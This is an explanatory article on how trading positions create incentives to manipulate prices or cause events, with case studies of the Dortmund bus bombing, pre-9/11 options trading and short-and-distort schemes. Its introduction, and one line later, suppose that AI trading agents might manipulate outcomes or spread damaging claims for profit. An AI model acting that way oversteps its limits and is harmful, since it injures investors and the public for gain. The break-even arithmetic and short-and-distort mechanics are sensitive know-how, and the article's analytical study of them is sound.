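# Whether profit-maximizing trading agents gain incentives to influence events outside markets

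## Why holding a position creates an interest in the outcome

A trading agent is a person, firm or computer program that buys and sells financial assets to make money. Its profit depends largely on events outside the market, such as a company losing a lawsuit, a harvest failing or a candidate winning an election. In the textbook account, a trader profits by forecasting such events better than other people. A trader can also take a position that pays if an event happens and then help bring the event about. People have done this with bets, shares and options, sometimes through crime and sometimes through ordinary lobbying. Researchers and regulators now ask whether AI systems that trade for profit would do the same.

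### What a position pays

A position is a holding, such as shares, an option or a bet, whose value depends on a later price or event. In the simplest case, someone who buys a share at $60 makes $20 if they sell it at $80, so while they hold it they have a financial interest in the company doing well.

A short seller has the opposite interest and profits when the price falls. The short seller borrows a share, sells it at once, and later has to buy one back to return to the lender. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, gives the example of a share sold short at $60 and bought back at $40, for a profit of $20 before fees. If the price rises to $80 instead, the short seller loses $20.

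A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. A buyer who pays $3 for the right to sell a share at $60 makes $17 if the share falls to $40, and loses only the $3 if it stays above $60. Because puts cost little compared with what they may pay, a person with modest savings can gain a large financial interest in a company's misfortune.

An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. People trade these contracts on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket. The law firm Dechert gives an example in its guide *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (the CFTC is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives in the United States). A trader pays $0.75 for a contract that pays $1 if more than eight inches of snow fall on New York City on a given day. Ten inches fall, and the trader makes a profit of $0.25.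 The person who took the other side gets nothing, and would have been better off if eight inches or less had fallen.

A person's interest in an outcome depends on everything they hold, so a short sale by itself is weak evidence of ill will. The SEC's *Short Sales* (2011) notes that market makers and other investors also sell short to meet sudden demand or to hedge, that is, to offset the risk of something they own. An investor who owns 1,000 shares and has sold another 1,000 short gains nothing whether the price rises or falls. An employee who buys puts on her employer's stock still risks losing her salary if the company does badly.

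### Three ways to move a price

Economists usually classify market manipulation using a scheme from *Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992). The short definitions here follow the restatement in *Trading networks, abnormal motifs and stock manipulation* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2013).

Trade-based manipulation uses only buying and selling, with no false statements or publicly visible acts. It is harder to profit from than it looks, because a trader who buys heavily pushes the price up and pays more for each further share, then pushes the price back down when selling and gets less for each one. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, call this the unraveling problem. Allen and Gale showed that a trader who knows nothing special about the company can still make money if other investors think the heavy buyer may know something good about it, because they keep the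 price up while the trader sells.

Information-based manipulation works by spreading false information or rumours. Aggarwal and Wu give the example of Jonathan Lebed, a New Jersey teenager who made $800,000 by manipulating stocks 11 times through posts on Yahoo's finance boards.

Action-based manipulation means changing an asset's real or perceived value through an act other than trading. Commodity producers are well placed to do this. *No-Arbitrage Commodity Option Pricing with Market Manipulation* (2019) models a producer that holds derivatives on the good it makes and changes its rate of production to move the price. By varying that rate at random, the producer can also make the price more volatile, which makes options more valuable.

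Action-based manipulation largely avoids the unraveling problem. A trader who spreads a false rumour has to sell before people learn the truth, and one who only buys and sells has to get out before the price falls. But if a factory has actually closed, the shares are worth less, so their price stays down and the short seller can buy them back without rushing.

With event contracts, there is also outcome manipulation, which means changing the event on which a position pays, or the measurement or report that settles it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, a preprint from a private research unit, treats tampering with the settlement as a separate category, resolution manipulation, because the remedies differ. A sports body can police a match, but it doesn't control who reports the result to the exchange. For the contract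 holder, the two kinds of manipulation are equivalent, since either one makes the contract pay.

Nobody really knows how common each kind of manipulation is. Jiang and colleagues say trade-based manipulation is more common because it is easier to carry out. Aggarwal and Wu found 142 cases in SEC litigation releases from 1990 to 2001, most of which involved rumours, sham trades or similar conduct. The manipulators were typically people close to the company or the market, such as insiders, brokers and large shareholders, and the great majority wanted the price to rise. This is weak evidence that traders seldom profit from harming companies, because the sample includes only people against whom the SEC brought a case, and Aggarwal and Wu link the shortage of downward cases to restrictions on short selling. The sample therefore provides little evidence of what traders would do where a bet on a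 fall is cheap and easy to place.

### When acting pays

A position gives its holder a reason to want an outcome. Whether it gives a reason to do anything about it depends on size. Suppose a trader holds N contracts, each of which pays w if the event happens. Some act would raise the probability of the event by Δp. The act costs c, there is a chance q that the authorities catch and punish the trader, and the penalty is then F. Acting pays, on average, when

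N · w · Δp > c + q · F

The left side is the expected gain from acting and the right side is the expected cost. For example, suppose a trader holds contracts that pay $1 and can raise the probability of payment from 20% to 95%. Acting costs $3,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $50,000 penalty, so the expected cost is $3,000 + 0.1 × $50,000 = $8,000. Each contract gains $0.75 in expected value, so the trader breaks even at $8,000 ÷ $0.75, or about 10,667 contracts. After subtracting the expected cost, a trader with 20,000 contracts has an expected net gain of $7,000 ($15,000 − $8,000), while one with 5,000 contracts has an expected net loss of $4,250 ($3,750 − $8,000).

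Both of these traders want the event to happen, and both could take the same action to bring it about, but only the larger one has a reason to. The gain rises with every additional contract, while the price of a bribe or a broken window stays the same, and most of the worry about large positions comes from this difference.

The condition can also be used to calculate what it would take to deter a trader. For the trader with 20,000 contracts, the expected cost has to reach $15,000. The penalty would have to rise from $50,000 to $120,000 if the chance of punishment stayed at 10%, or the chance of punishment would have to rise to 24% if the penalty stayed the same.

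Shares and options have no fixed payment w, so the expected change in the value of each share or option replaces w · Δp. A short seller of 100,000 shares who can lower the price by $2 stands to gain $200,000, less the cost of the act and the expected penalty.

Nechepurenko adds one more cost to the same balance, the effect of the trader's own orders on the price, and then considers a trader who borrows. Leverage, which lets a trader hold a larger position than their own capital would buy, raises N but not the cost of a bribe. If the other costs also stay fixed, acting becomes profitable above some level of borrowing, however small the trader's own stake. But a bigger position is easier to notice, so q may rise with N, and if a court confiscates winnings, F rises with N too. Once an extra contract adds more to these costs than to the expected gain, a larger position weakens the incentive to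 act.

The inequality gives a necessary condition for a trader who cares only about money and estimates correctly, but it does not predict what a given person will do. It gives the same weight to a one-in-ten chance of losing $50,000 and a certain loss of $5,000, although most people would not consider them equal. Prison and disgrace are hard to express in dollars, and many people would refuse to do certain things however large their position. The trader's estimates of Δp and q may also be badly wrong, so an act that looks profitable can be ruinous. The figures in the example are invented, and Nechepurenko warns against ranking kinds of event by made-up costs, because how easily someone can influence a football match or an economic statistic has to be established with evidence.

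### Holding first, or buying in order to act

The trader in the example already had the contracts, so acting adds the same 75 cents of expected value to each one whether the trader paid 20 cents or 60. But someone who holds nothing yet and buys because he plans to act needs sellers, and his own buying raises the price.

Suppose the contract trades at 20 cents, matching the event's 20% chance, and every thousand contracts the trader buys push the price up by one cent. After he buys 20,000 contracts, the price is 40 cents and he has paid 30 cents on average. His expected gain falls from 75 cents to 65 cents a contract, and his net profit falls from $7,000 to $5,000. The break-even position rises from 10,667 contracts to about 11,560.

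In a thinner market, where fewer people stand ready to sell, the plan may fail at any size. Suppose the price rises by five cents per thousand contracts. After he buys 15,000 contracts, it reaches 95 cents, which is all a contract is worth even once he has acted, so he gains nothing by buying more. His expected gain up to then is $5,625, which does not cover the $8,000 cost of the act. With these numbers, no purchase is large enough to pay for the act if the price rises by more than about three and a half cents per thousand contracts. Thin markets therefore protect outcomes to some degree, because nobody can place a large enough bet at prices that would make the act profitable.

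Exchanges can impose a similar cap by rule. According to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), much of the early research on prediction markets used venues such as the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, which limited each trader to a few thousand dollars. A trader limited to $2,000 can own at most 10,000 contracts at 20 cents, just under break-even in the example. The reassuring results of that research may not apply to venues that allow far larger bets.

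Someone who buys in order to act has an advantage over an existing holder because he can choose which event to influence. The existing holder may be unable to influence the events that affect what she already owns. The buyer can search thousands of contracts for an event that is easy to influence and priced as unlikely. Low odds matter because they leave more room to raise the probability. An act can add 75 percentage points only to an event that starts at 25% or less. However, his purchases leave a record, and investigators look for large bets placed on an improbable event shortly before it happens.

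There is some evidence that traders try to influence an outcome more when they can gain more from it or when doing so costs less. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at its start. A holder can tip the result by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the close. After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. Part of the price movement reversed within seconds, as one would expect if nobody had learned anything new about Bitcoin. The jump in order flow was nearly four times as large in windows where the bet was close to even, because a small price change affects the probability most there. The windows with the most lopsided last-second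 trading, which the paper classifies as manipulated, fell disproportionately at night and at weekends, when moving Bitcoin's price costs less. A thin market in the underlying asset therefore makes manipulation cheaper, although a thin market in the contract limits how much a trader can win.

In mid-August, Polymarket began settling the contract on a price averaged over 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much, and the pattern largely disappeared.

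Dai and colleagues argue against the innocent explanation that dealers who had sold the contracts were hedging. They say that the late trading also overturned bets that were 90% or more decided, where a dealer has almost nothing left to hedge, and that a hedger would build up a position over the whole window instead of in one burst at the end. That seems right to me, at least about the order flow.

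The figures for individual traders are weaker evidence. Dai and colleagues use profits to identify 921 likely manipulators, and find that these accounts' profits fell from $7.4 million before the rule change to $8,000 after it. Accounts chosen for an unusually good period tend to do worse in the next one anyway, so the rule change probably did not cause the entire drop.

### The same incentive in shareholders and managers

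The inequality applies to beneficial acts as well as harmful ones. Companies rely on the same reasoning when they pay executives in shares. If a chief executive owns 100,000 shares and adds $2 to the value of each by fixing a failing product, she gains $200,000. The act is lawful, so q · F is zero, and the other shareholders gain too.

Outside investors face a break-even point too. Suppose a $500,000 campaign would raise a company's value by $10 million. An investor with 1% of the shares would pay the full $500,000 to gain $100,000, and so would leave the campaign to somebody else. The campaign is profitable only for an investor who owns more than 5%, which is why activist funds buy large blocks of shares before they press a board for changes.

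Read literally, Allen and Gale's definition of action-based manipulation covers an executive who fixes her company's product, since she has changed the real value of an asset she holds. Nobody would call her a manipulator. She has the same form of incentive as a saboteur, but they differ in what they do and whom it hurts. The direction of the position matters because a shareholder gains when the company does well and a short seller gains when it does badly. *Negative Activism* (Bliss, Molk and Partnoy, 2020) describes a counterpart to shareholder activism that involves dismantling or disabling the sources of a company's value.

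Allen and Gale note in the working-paper version of *Stock Price Manipulation* that the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made it illegal for managers to sell their own firm's shares short. Managers can damage their firm, so the Act bars them from holding a position that would profit from the damage. Owning shares can also reward misconduct, since an executive with shares to sell can profit from a false profit figure. Aggarwal and Wu cite Enron, where insiders manipulated the accounts.

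### Incentive, means, discovery and action

A trader will influence an event only if it has an incentive to, has the means, discovers a way to do it, and acts on that discovery. It helps to consider these four conditions separately for any trader and event.

A trader with 20,000 snowfall contracts has an incentive to make it snow but no means of doing so. However, the contract settles on a measurement, and someone with access to the instrument might be able to change the reading. Most holders would never think of that, and most of those who did would presumably leave the instrument alone because they feared prosecution or thought tampering was wrong.

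Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Given accurate figures, we can calculate whether a trader has an incentive to influence an event. Whether it has the means depends on who can affect the event. JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* reports a staff advisory warning that contracts which settle on the action of one person or a small group, such as a referee's decisions, may carry a heightened risk of manipulation. Whether the trader discovers a way to influence the event depends on what it knows and how it looks for profit, which is a particularly open question for AI traders. Only a trader's conduct shows whether it uses a method it knows about. Formal models tend to start with traders who already know that they can affect the result, as in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014).

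The Bitcoin contracts give a rough idea of how few of the traders with an interest in an outcome may try to influence it. About 243,000 accounts traded the five-minute contract in the main period that Dai and colleagues studied, and anyone holding one at the close had an interest in Bitcoin's price at that moment. They classify 821 of those accounts, about one in three hundred, as manipulators. The trading records do not show whether the others lacked the money to move Bitcoin's price, never thought of trying, or decided against it.

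## The 2017 bombing of Borussia Dortmund's team bus

On 11 April 2017, a 28-year-old electrician, identified in German reports as Sergej W., set off three bombs beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a German football club. He had bought put options on the club's shares that day and hoped the attack would make their price fall. He later confessed to the bombing and the bet, and a court convicted him.

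### The attack and the false trail

Borussia Dortmund was the only football club on the German stock exchange. Its team was due to play AS Monaco that evening in the Champions League, Europe's main club competition. Sergej W. had called in sick to work, checked into the team's hotel the day before and demanded a room with a view of the road, according to The Irish Times' *Borussia Dortmund bus was bombed to cash in on shares*. Investigators believe he watched the bus pull out at about 7.15 pm and used a remote control to set off bombs he had hidden in a hedge.

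The bombs contained metal bolts, one of which lodged in the headrest of Marc Bartra, a Spanish defender. The blasts broke Bartra's wrist and damaged a police officer's inner ear, according to The Local's *Man accused of bombing Dortmund football team bus admits to crime*. In the chaos afterwards, Sergej W. walked calmly into the hotel restaurant and ordered a steak.

Police found letters at the scene that gave an Islamist motive. They took an Iraqi man into custody but soon cleared him, according to Oman Observer's *Man goes on trial for bomb attack on Dortmund team bus*. Investigators came to believe that Sergej W. had left the letters himself to draw their attention away from the share price.

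### Reconstructing the bet

The reports give different figures for almost every part of the bet. When police arrested Sergej W., federal prosecutors said in a statement quoted by Goal that he had bought 15,000 put options on the day of the attack and that they ran until 17 June. By the trial, prosecutors alleged that he had bought more than 26,000, according to theScore's *Borussia Dortmund bus bombing suspect admits to attack, denies intent to kill*. A trader in Austria who had noticed the purchases put the number at 60,000.

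The German broadcaster DW reported at the time of the arrest that he had paid €78,000 for options on 15,000 shares. The Irish Times reported that he took out a €78,000 consumer loan six days before the attack. The two figures may refer to the same money, but he may not have spent the whole loan on options. None of these reports gives the strike prices, the fixed prices at which the options entitled him to sell.

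The estimates of his hoped-for profit range from tens of thousands of euros to about four million:

| Who gave the estimate | Hoped-for profit | Assumed fall in the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sergej W., in his confession | Some tens of thousands of euros | Not stated |
| Prosecutors, at the trial | Up to €500,000 | One euro |
| German media, after the arrest | Up to €3.9 million | A large fall after a player's death |

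The first figure comes from the Belgian broadcaster BRF, the second from DW's *Dortmund bus bomb suspect wanted 'to get rich'* (2017) and the third from Middle East Eye's *German-Russian man arrested over staging Dortmund attack 'to make money'*.

The prosecutors' figure is hard to reconcile with the reported number of options. A put on one share gains at most about a euro when the share falls by a euro, so 15,000 puts would have gained about €15,000, and 60,000 about €60,000. To make €500,000, he would have needed options on about 500,000 shares. Each option may have covered many shares, or one of the figures may be wrong. Prosecutors may also have meant a fall *to* one euro, which would have been much larger and would have required fewer options.

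The shares fell by only 3% to 5%, depending on the report, and later recovered. Sergej W. allegedly sold his options days after the attack and made €5,900, according to The Local.

### Why the bet looked attractive and failed

A consumer loan was enough to pay for the bet. If he did spend €78,000, he would have received more than six times that amount by the prosecutors' estimate and about fifty times by the highest estimates.

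The attack could also plausibly have lowered the club's share price. A football club depends on its players much as a manufacturer depends on its machines, a comparison Dortmund's chief executive made in 2013, according to BloombergQuint's *The get rich quick scheme that almost killed a German soccer team*. Prosecutors argued in the indictment that if the attack had killed or seriously injured several players, the club could not have competed for the foreseeable future and its shares would have lost much of their value.

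Bartra was the only player hurt, and the team played Monaco the next day and lost. Dortmund's share price fell slightly, but the defeat may have caused part of that fall, since losing a match can also lower a football club's value.

The bomber said he had meant only to spread fear. If so, he overestimated how much investors would care about a frightening attack that left the team able to play. The prosecution said he had meant to kill, in which case the bombs failed and nobody learned how the market would have reacted to the attack he planned. The Irish Times reports that investigators believed the bombs could have ripped through the bus if he had placed them higher in the hedge.

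He also badly underestimated the chance that police would catch him, or else gave it little thought. Both the probability of punishment and the penalty in the break-even condition were very high. He was sentenced to 14 years in prison, and even a profit of €500,000 comes to only about €36,000 per year of that sentence. It is hard to see how the attack could have been worth it on any realistic estimate, but he acted on his own estimates, and a severe penalty deters a trader only if he expects to face it.

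### How the position became evidence

Middle East Eye reports that employees of Comdirect, the online bank he traded through, alerted police to the purchase. They reportedly suspected money laundering. According to BloombergQuint, the Austrian trader, a Dortmund fan who dealt in sports stocks, wrote separately to the club's lawyer about the previous day's strange purchases.

Investigators learned the buyer's name from the account used for the trade. He had made the purchase only hours before the explosion, using the internet connection of the hotel where the team was staying. The bet paid only if the shares fell, which gave him a motive, and investigators traced the recent loan through his bank records. Police watched him for several days and arrested him on 21 April, ten days after the attack.

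Someone who bombs for profit has to hold a position in somebody's name and later collect the money, which leaves a financial record that a bomber with a political motive does not need to leave. In September 2001, an analyst remarked in Investment Executive's *Stock charts underline possibility of terrorist profiteering* that every options contract that changes hands leaves a distinct trail. A trader could use another person's account, but that person would then know something and might talk.

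Sergej W. also stood out because he made a large bet on a small company. He could have hidden the same sum more easily among options on a stock index, which far more people trade, but an attack on a football team would not have moved the index. So bets like his tend to be easiest to notice in the markets where one person's violence can most easily change a price.

The purchase alone would not have proved much, since people buy puts every day to hedge or because they expect bad news, and some will happen to buy just before a disaster. This purchase was incriminating when combined with the hotel, the timing and the loan.

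At the trial, the bet was relevant to his intent as well as his identity. Prosecutors argued that he needed to kill or badly injure players to bring the share price down. His lawyer replied that only two of the hundreds of metal studs had struck the bus, which suggested that he had not meant to hit it. The court sided with the prosecution on intent. Judge Peter Windgaetter said the defendant had expected deaths, according to Firstpost's *German man responsible for shrapnel bomb attack on Borussia Dortmund bus sentenced* (2018).

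On 27 November 2018 the court found him guilty of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison. DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) reports that prosecutors had asked for a life sentence and the defence for less than ten years for causing an explosion.

### How common such attacks are

Attacks of this kind appear to be very rare. Holger Münch, the head of Germany's federal criminal police, said that his force had never experienced an attack that turned out to be stock-market manipulation. His remark covers only Germany. The known cases are also a minimum, because police might have missed a financial motive behind an earlier attack, especially if the attacker left a convincing false trail.

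Anyone willing to do this has many possible targets. DW's *Borussia Dortmund suspect may have planned more attacks* (2017) reports that Sergej W.'s internet history showed he had looked into several other companies before the attack. Such attacks are probably rare more because most people are unwilling to kill for money and fear prison than because there are too few companies a violent person could damage.

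Researchers have also approached the question from the other side, by searching trading records for unusual bets shortly before attacks.

### Options trading before 11 September 2001

The best-known example involves trading in American Airlines and United Airlines options before terrorists hijacked the airlines' planes on 11 September 2001. On 6 September, traders bought about 25 United puts for every call (the right to buy a share at a fixed price, which gains value when the share price rises). On 10 September, the ratio for American was about six to one. Commentators who believed the normal ratio was about one to one suspected that the terrorists or their associates had bet on the attacks.

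Poteshman (2006), in *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*, asked how unusual these figures were. He used daily records from 1990 onward of options on the 1,000 largest US companies to work out the normal range, and compared it with the four trading days before the attacks. Commentators had picked out the most extreme day, so he compared the highest value in those four days with the highest values in other four-day periods.

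Poteshman's results depended on the measure he used. The ordinary put-call ratio is misleading because it counts both puts bought and puts sold, even though people who sell puts lose money when the share price falls. He therefore constructed a ratio of all option trades that gain from a fall to all those that gain from a rise. The highest value for either airline was at the 49th percentile, just below the median.

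Poteshman then looked only at puts bought, after allowing for normal trading, since buying puts would have been the simplest way to profit from the attacks. For American on 10 September, this measure was 3.83 standard deviations above average, at the 96th percentile of four-day highs. He gave this result more weight and concluded that put buying had been unusually high, which was consistent with somebody having traded on advance knowledge.

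However, an average large company would exceed the 96th percentile in one four-day period out of 25, or two or three times a year. Poteshman also compared the higher of two airlines' values with the normal range for a single company, a limitation he acknowledges in a footnote. If the two airlines' options traded independently, the chance that at least one would exceed the 96th percentile would be 1 − 0.96², or about 8%.

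Poteshman himself sets out several other reasons for doubt, most of which come from an article in the financial newspaper *Barron's*:

- The heaviest trading in American's options was not in the cheapest puts with the least time to run, which would have paid an informed buyer the most.
- An analyst had advised investors to sell American's shares the week before.
- United's shares had recently fallen, which may have led some traders to buy puts.
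- The dealers who sold the options did not raise their prices, as they would have if they had suspected that the buyers knew something.

He also cites the crash of an American Airlines plane in New York on 12 November 2001. Three trading days earlier, the company's put-call ratio had been 7.74, higher than on the day before the September attacks. Investigators all but ruled out terrorism, so nobody could have been trading on knowledge of a plot.

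The strongest evidence against the suspicion came from tracing the buyers. According to Snopes, the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, found that the unusual trading was innocuous. It attributed 95% of the United puts bought on 6 September to a single American institutional investor with no conceivable ties to al-Qaeda, which also bought 115,000 American Airlines shares as part of the same strategy. It traced much of the trading in American on 10 September to a newsletter that had recommended the trade to its subscribers the day before, which would explain why Poteshman found the most unusual put buying on that day.

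These findings do not rule out a small bet elsewhere. Poteshman found no clear sign of unusual trading in options on airlines as a group or on the S&P 500 index. But trading in the index options was more than 100 times trading in options on either airline, so a modest bet on the index would have been almost invisible.

### Foreknowledge and motive

Even if someone had bought puts because they knew about the September attacks, that would not show that anyone carried out the attacks for profit. The buyer might have been an associate of the attackers or a stranger who overheard the plan, and neither would have changed the probability of the attack by buying options. An attacker with a political aim might also buy puts to raise money for his cause, but if he would have attacked anyway, the position did not cause the attack. Trading might even be a mistake for him, because an unusual purchase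 could alert the authorities beforehand.

All of these people could leave the same trading record. To show that an attack was for profit, investigators need evidence that the attacker would not have attacked without the trading position. In the Dortmund case, they had Sergej W.'s research into other companies, the loan he took out days beforehand and, eventually, his admission that he had wanted to bring down the share price.

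## Short-and-distort campaigns

The Dortmund bomber tried to lower a share price with explosives, but a trader can do so far more cheaply by publishing something damaging about the company. When the trader has sold the shares short and the claim is false or misleading, critics call this short-and-distort. It is a form of information-based manipulation, and Reuters' *Short & distort?* describes it as the mirror image of the "pump and dump", in which promoters talk up shares they own and then sell them.

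### From the short sale to the buyback

Suppose a trader sells 100,000 borrowed shares at $20, then posts an article claiming that the company has hidden debts. Some shareholders sell at once because they can't check the claim and fear that others will sell first. The price drops to $18, and the trader buys 100,000 shares from them, returns these to the lender and keeps $200,000 before fees. A week later the company proves the claim false and the price returns to $20. The people who sold to the trader have lost $2 a share.

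The short seller needs the price to stay down only until he has bought the shares back. After that, he loses no money if the company refutes the article. According to FA Magazine, short sellers sometimes have only minutes or hours to cash out.

The panic also lets the short seller avoid the unraveling problem. If he had pushed the price down by his own selling, buying back the shares would have pushed it up again. Instead, frightened shareholders sell him the shares he needs while the price is low.

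Even a small position can meet the break-even condition, because an article costs little to write and a pseudonym lowers the chance of punishment. Lawyers told Reuters that cases against short sellers are rare, partly because of free speech protections and partly because companies hesitate to invite regulatory scrutiny. Anyone with enough readers can move a price, and an AI agent that posts messages could too. A law firm wrote on Mondaq that smaller companies' share prices are generally easier to move, because the public knows less about the companies and their shares trade less often.

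### How a false claim harms the company

Suppose the company in the example has to renew a $50 million loan next month. Its bank reads the article about hidden debts and asks for a higher interest rate, or refuses to lend. Suppliers want cash in advance. Customers buy elsewhere because they worry that nobody will honour their warranties, and some staff look for safer jobs. The company is now worth less, even though the article was false, and its shares may never fully recover.

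Claims that a company is insolvent are especially dangerous because they can come true if enough lenders believe them. The share price of Farmland Partners, a real-estate company, dropped sharply in 2018 after an anonymous author asked online whether the company could pay its debts, according to The Japan Times (2022).

A trader gains from this further damage only if he stays short instead of closing his position within hours. For a trader who stays short, publishing a falsehood works much like sabotage.

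Wong and Zhao (2017) found that companies reduced their investment, financing and payouts after activist short sellers publicly campaigned against them. But short sellers look for weak companies, which might have cut back anyway, and an accurate report would frighten lenders just as much as a false one.

### Mitts's study of anonymous attacks

Short-and-distort campaigns are hard to count because outsiders usually can't see who traded. In *Short and Distort* (2020), Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, looked for the traces such a campaign would leave in prices and options. He collected 14,730 articles that the investment website Seeking Alpha published under "Short Ideas" between 2010 and 2017. He dropped any article that came within a week of another about the same company, and any about a company worth less than $2 billion.

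He then compared pseudonymous authors with those who used their real names. Three hired workers looked at each author's profile, and he counted an author as pseudonymous only if all three found no identifiable person. He matched articles from the two groups by the company's size, profits, industry and share volatility, among other things. This left 2,900 articles, 1,720 of them pseudonymous.

For each article, Mitts estimated how the shares would normally have moved given the rest of the market, and subtracted that from their actual movement to get the abnormal return. Two days after a pseudonymous article, the shares were on average 1.06% below the expected level. By the fifth trading day, the gap had narrowed to 0.73%, a recovery of 31% of the fall. The shares in the other group showed no such recovery.

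These averages are small, and individual cases vary a good deal. In one of the cases they include, an author using the name SkyTides published an article in November 2016 alleging misconduct at the medical-device maker Insulet. The shares fell about 7% in three days, from $35.21 to $32.77, but were back above their starting price within four trading days of the article. Mitts found that someone had bought a large number of put options the day before the article appeared.

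The same thing happened on a smaller scale across the sample. He counted outstanding options whose fixed price was close to the current share price. Around the publication of a pseudonymous article, the number of puts rose about 8% relative to calls, compared with the change for articles by named authors. The exchange reports these totals with a day's delay, so people must have bought the puts the day before publication. From the second to the fifth day afterwards, while the shares were recovering, calls rose about 9% relative to puts.

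Somebody who knew an article was coming and expected the market to overreact would have traded this way. Mitts argues that only the author, people the author tipped off and perhaps the website's editors could have known about it beforehand. He acknowledges that he can't prove the authors were trading.

### The $20.1 billion estimate

Mitts also estimated how much sellers lost by trading at depressed prices. For each of the 1,720 pseudonymous articles, he took the shares traded on the day of publication and the next four trading days, and compared what sellers received with what they would have received at the price on the fifth day. The difference totaled $20.1 billion.

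Each seller who received too little sold to a buyer who paid too little, and most of those buyers presumably had nothing to do with the article, so the total is not an estimate of what the authors earned. It is about 0.4% of the $4.9 trillion of shares that changed hands. Mitts did not subtract a corresponding figure for named authors. He also used actual share prices, so any general rise in the market over those days would have added to the total.

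The losses are transfers between traders, so they do not make society as a whole poorer. But Mitts finds a social cost in the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell. Dealers widened this gap after pseudonymous articles that had pushed a price down, probably because they feared trading with someone better informed, and a wider gap makes trading more expensive for everyone.

### Why investors listen to strangers

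Investors might be expected to ignore an anonymous author who could be lying. Mitts explains why they don't with a model that Bénabou and Laroque published in 1992. An asset will pay either $1 or nothing, with equal probability, so it trades at 50 cents. An author with private but imperfect information then says which it will be. Let ρ be the probability that investors give to the author being honest, p the probability that the author's information is right, and q the probability that a dishonest author reports it truthfully. The probability π that the message is correct is

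π = ρp + (1 − ρ)[qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)]

Suppose investors think the author is as likely to be honest as not (ρ = 0.5), the author's information is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), and a dishonest author lies half the time. Then π is 0.65, and bad news from the author lowers the price from 50 cents to 35. If the news proves wrong, investors lower their estimate of the probability that the author is honest to (1 − p)ρ ÷ (1 − π), or about 0.29. The author's next warning then lowers the price only to about 41 cents. After more mistakes, the author's warnings would hardly move the price.

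An author who can start again under a new name returns to the original 0.5 and can cause the 15-cent fall again. Investors could protect themselves by disbelieving all newcomers, but they would then miss true warnings. Some honest authors have good reasons to hide their identity, such as an employer's rules or fear of an expensive lawsuit.

The data fit this account reasonably well. Mitts found the reversals and the unusual options trading mainly among authors with no record of earlier reversals, including first-time authors. Pseudonymous authors were also more likely to disappear. About 23% of their articles were the author's last, compared with 19% for named authors. The difference is small, and people abandon blogs for many reasons.

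### Block's challenge

*Distorting the Shorts* (Block, 2022) is the fullest published criticism of the study. Carson Block runs Muddy Waters, a firm that sells companies short and publishes reports about them, so he has a strong interest in discrediting the study. Mitts also has an interest, because he has done paid work for companies that short sellers had targeted. Farmland Partners was the first of these, according to Institutional Investor's *A Top Prosecutor, a Short Seller's Confession, and a Columbia Professor*.

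Seeking Alpha generally requires authors to disclose their positions, and Block found in Mitts's data that only 359 of the 1,720 pseudonymous articles (20.9%) disclosed a short position. Even if every author with missing information had been short, the share would be 40.6%. Share prices did not rebound after the articles that disclosed short positions, and their authors did not seem to buy puts beforehand. In Block's analysis, the rebound came almost entirely from articles published within ten days of a company's earnings announcement, when prices and options trading are volatile anyway. He reports that the pattern disappears if the minimum company size is $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion.

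Mitts replied to the first point in the New York Times that some authors could be lying about their positions. A manipulator has an obvious reason to lie, but that possibility means the data can't establish who was short. The missing rebound after articles by disclosed short sellers is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance could easily hide a rebound of a third of a percentage point. Given how much returns vary across the sample, the average for 359 articles has a standard error of about a quarter of a point.

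The other two objections are harder to answer. First, Mitts did not match articles by their distance from an earnings announcement. Such announcements would explain the difference between his two groups only if they affected pseudonymous articles more, which could well be the case. Second, a finding about manipulation should not depend on whether the smallest company in the sample is worth $1.5 billion or $2 billion, especially since smaller companies are easier to manipulate.

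Mitts's regression raises another doubt. It implies that after a pseudonymous article and a 10% fall, the shares rose on average by only about half a percentage point over the next few days, whereas after an article by a named author and the same fall, they dropped about 1.3 points further. Most of the difference comes from this further drop, which may mean that investors are slow to believe accurate reports by named authors.

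The study therefore gives some reason to suspect that people traded on advance knowledge of anonymous articles. It does not establish how many of the articles were false or who profited.

### The case against Andrew Left

Andrew Left published under the name of his firm, Citron Research, and appeared often on financial television. His reputation moved prices, so he did not need a pseudonym. In July 2024 US prosecutors charged him with securities fraud. They alleged that he made at least $16 million, according to The Irish Times' *Short seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud* (2026). Other reports put the figure at $21 million.

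As in the example with the $20 shares, Left allegedly took a position in a company popular with small investors, published a dramatic comment, often with a target price, and quickly closed the position when the price moved. Prosecutors said he had placed orders to trade against his own recommendation before he published it, according to Protos' *AMD loses $67 billion over China concerns*.

He did this with both long and short positions. In one example from the charges, he announced that Citron was buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and expected the price to rise from $143 to $165. He sold at about $150 to $151, roughly a third of the way to that target, and made at least $960,000, according to International Business Times UK's *Who Is Andrew Left?*. In another, he sold short the cannabis company Cronos, criticised it in public and soon reduced his position. He wrote in a message that profiting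 from the small investors who traded on his commentary was like taking "candy from a baby".

Prosecutors also accused him of deceptions unrelated to the companies. They said he gave hedge funds advance notice of his reports for a share of their profits and hid the payments with false invoices. He also allegedly implied that he managed other people's money, although Citron had never had outside investors.

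Left took the unusual step of testifying. "Everything I wrote was what I believed to be true," he told the jury, according to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*. He argued that no rule required him to hold a position for any set time after giving an opinion. In court filings, he said that fraud means depriving people of property, but the government accused him only of withholding information about his own trades. He argued that if commentators had to disclose their trades, they would publish less of the truth.

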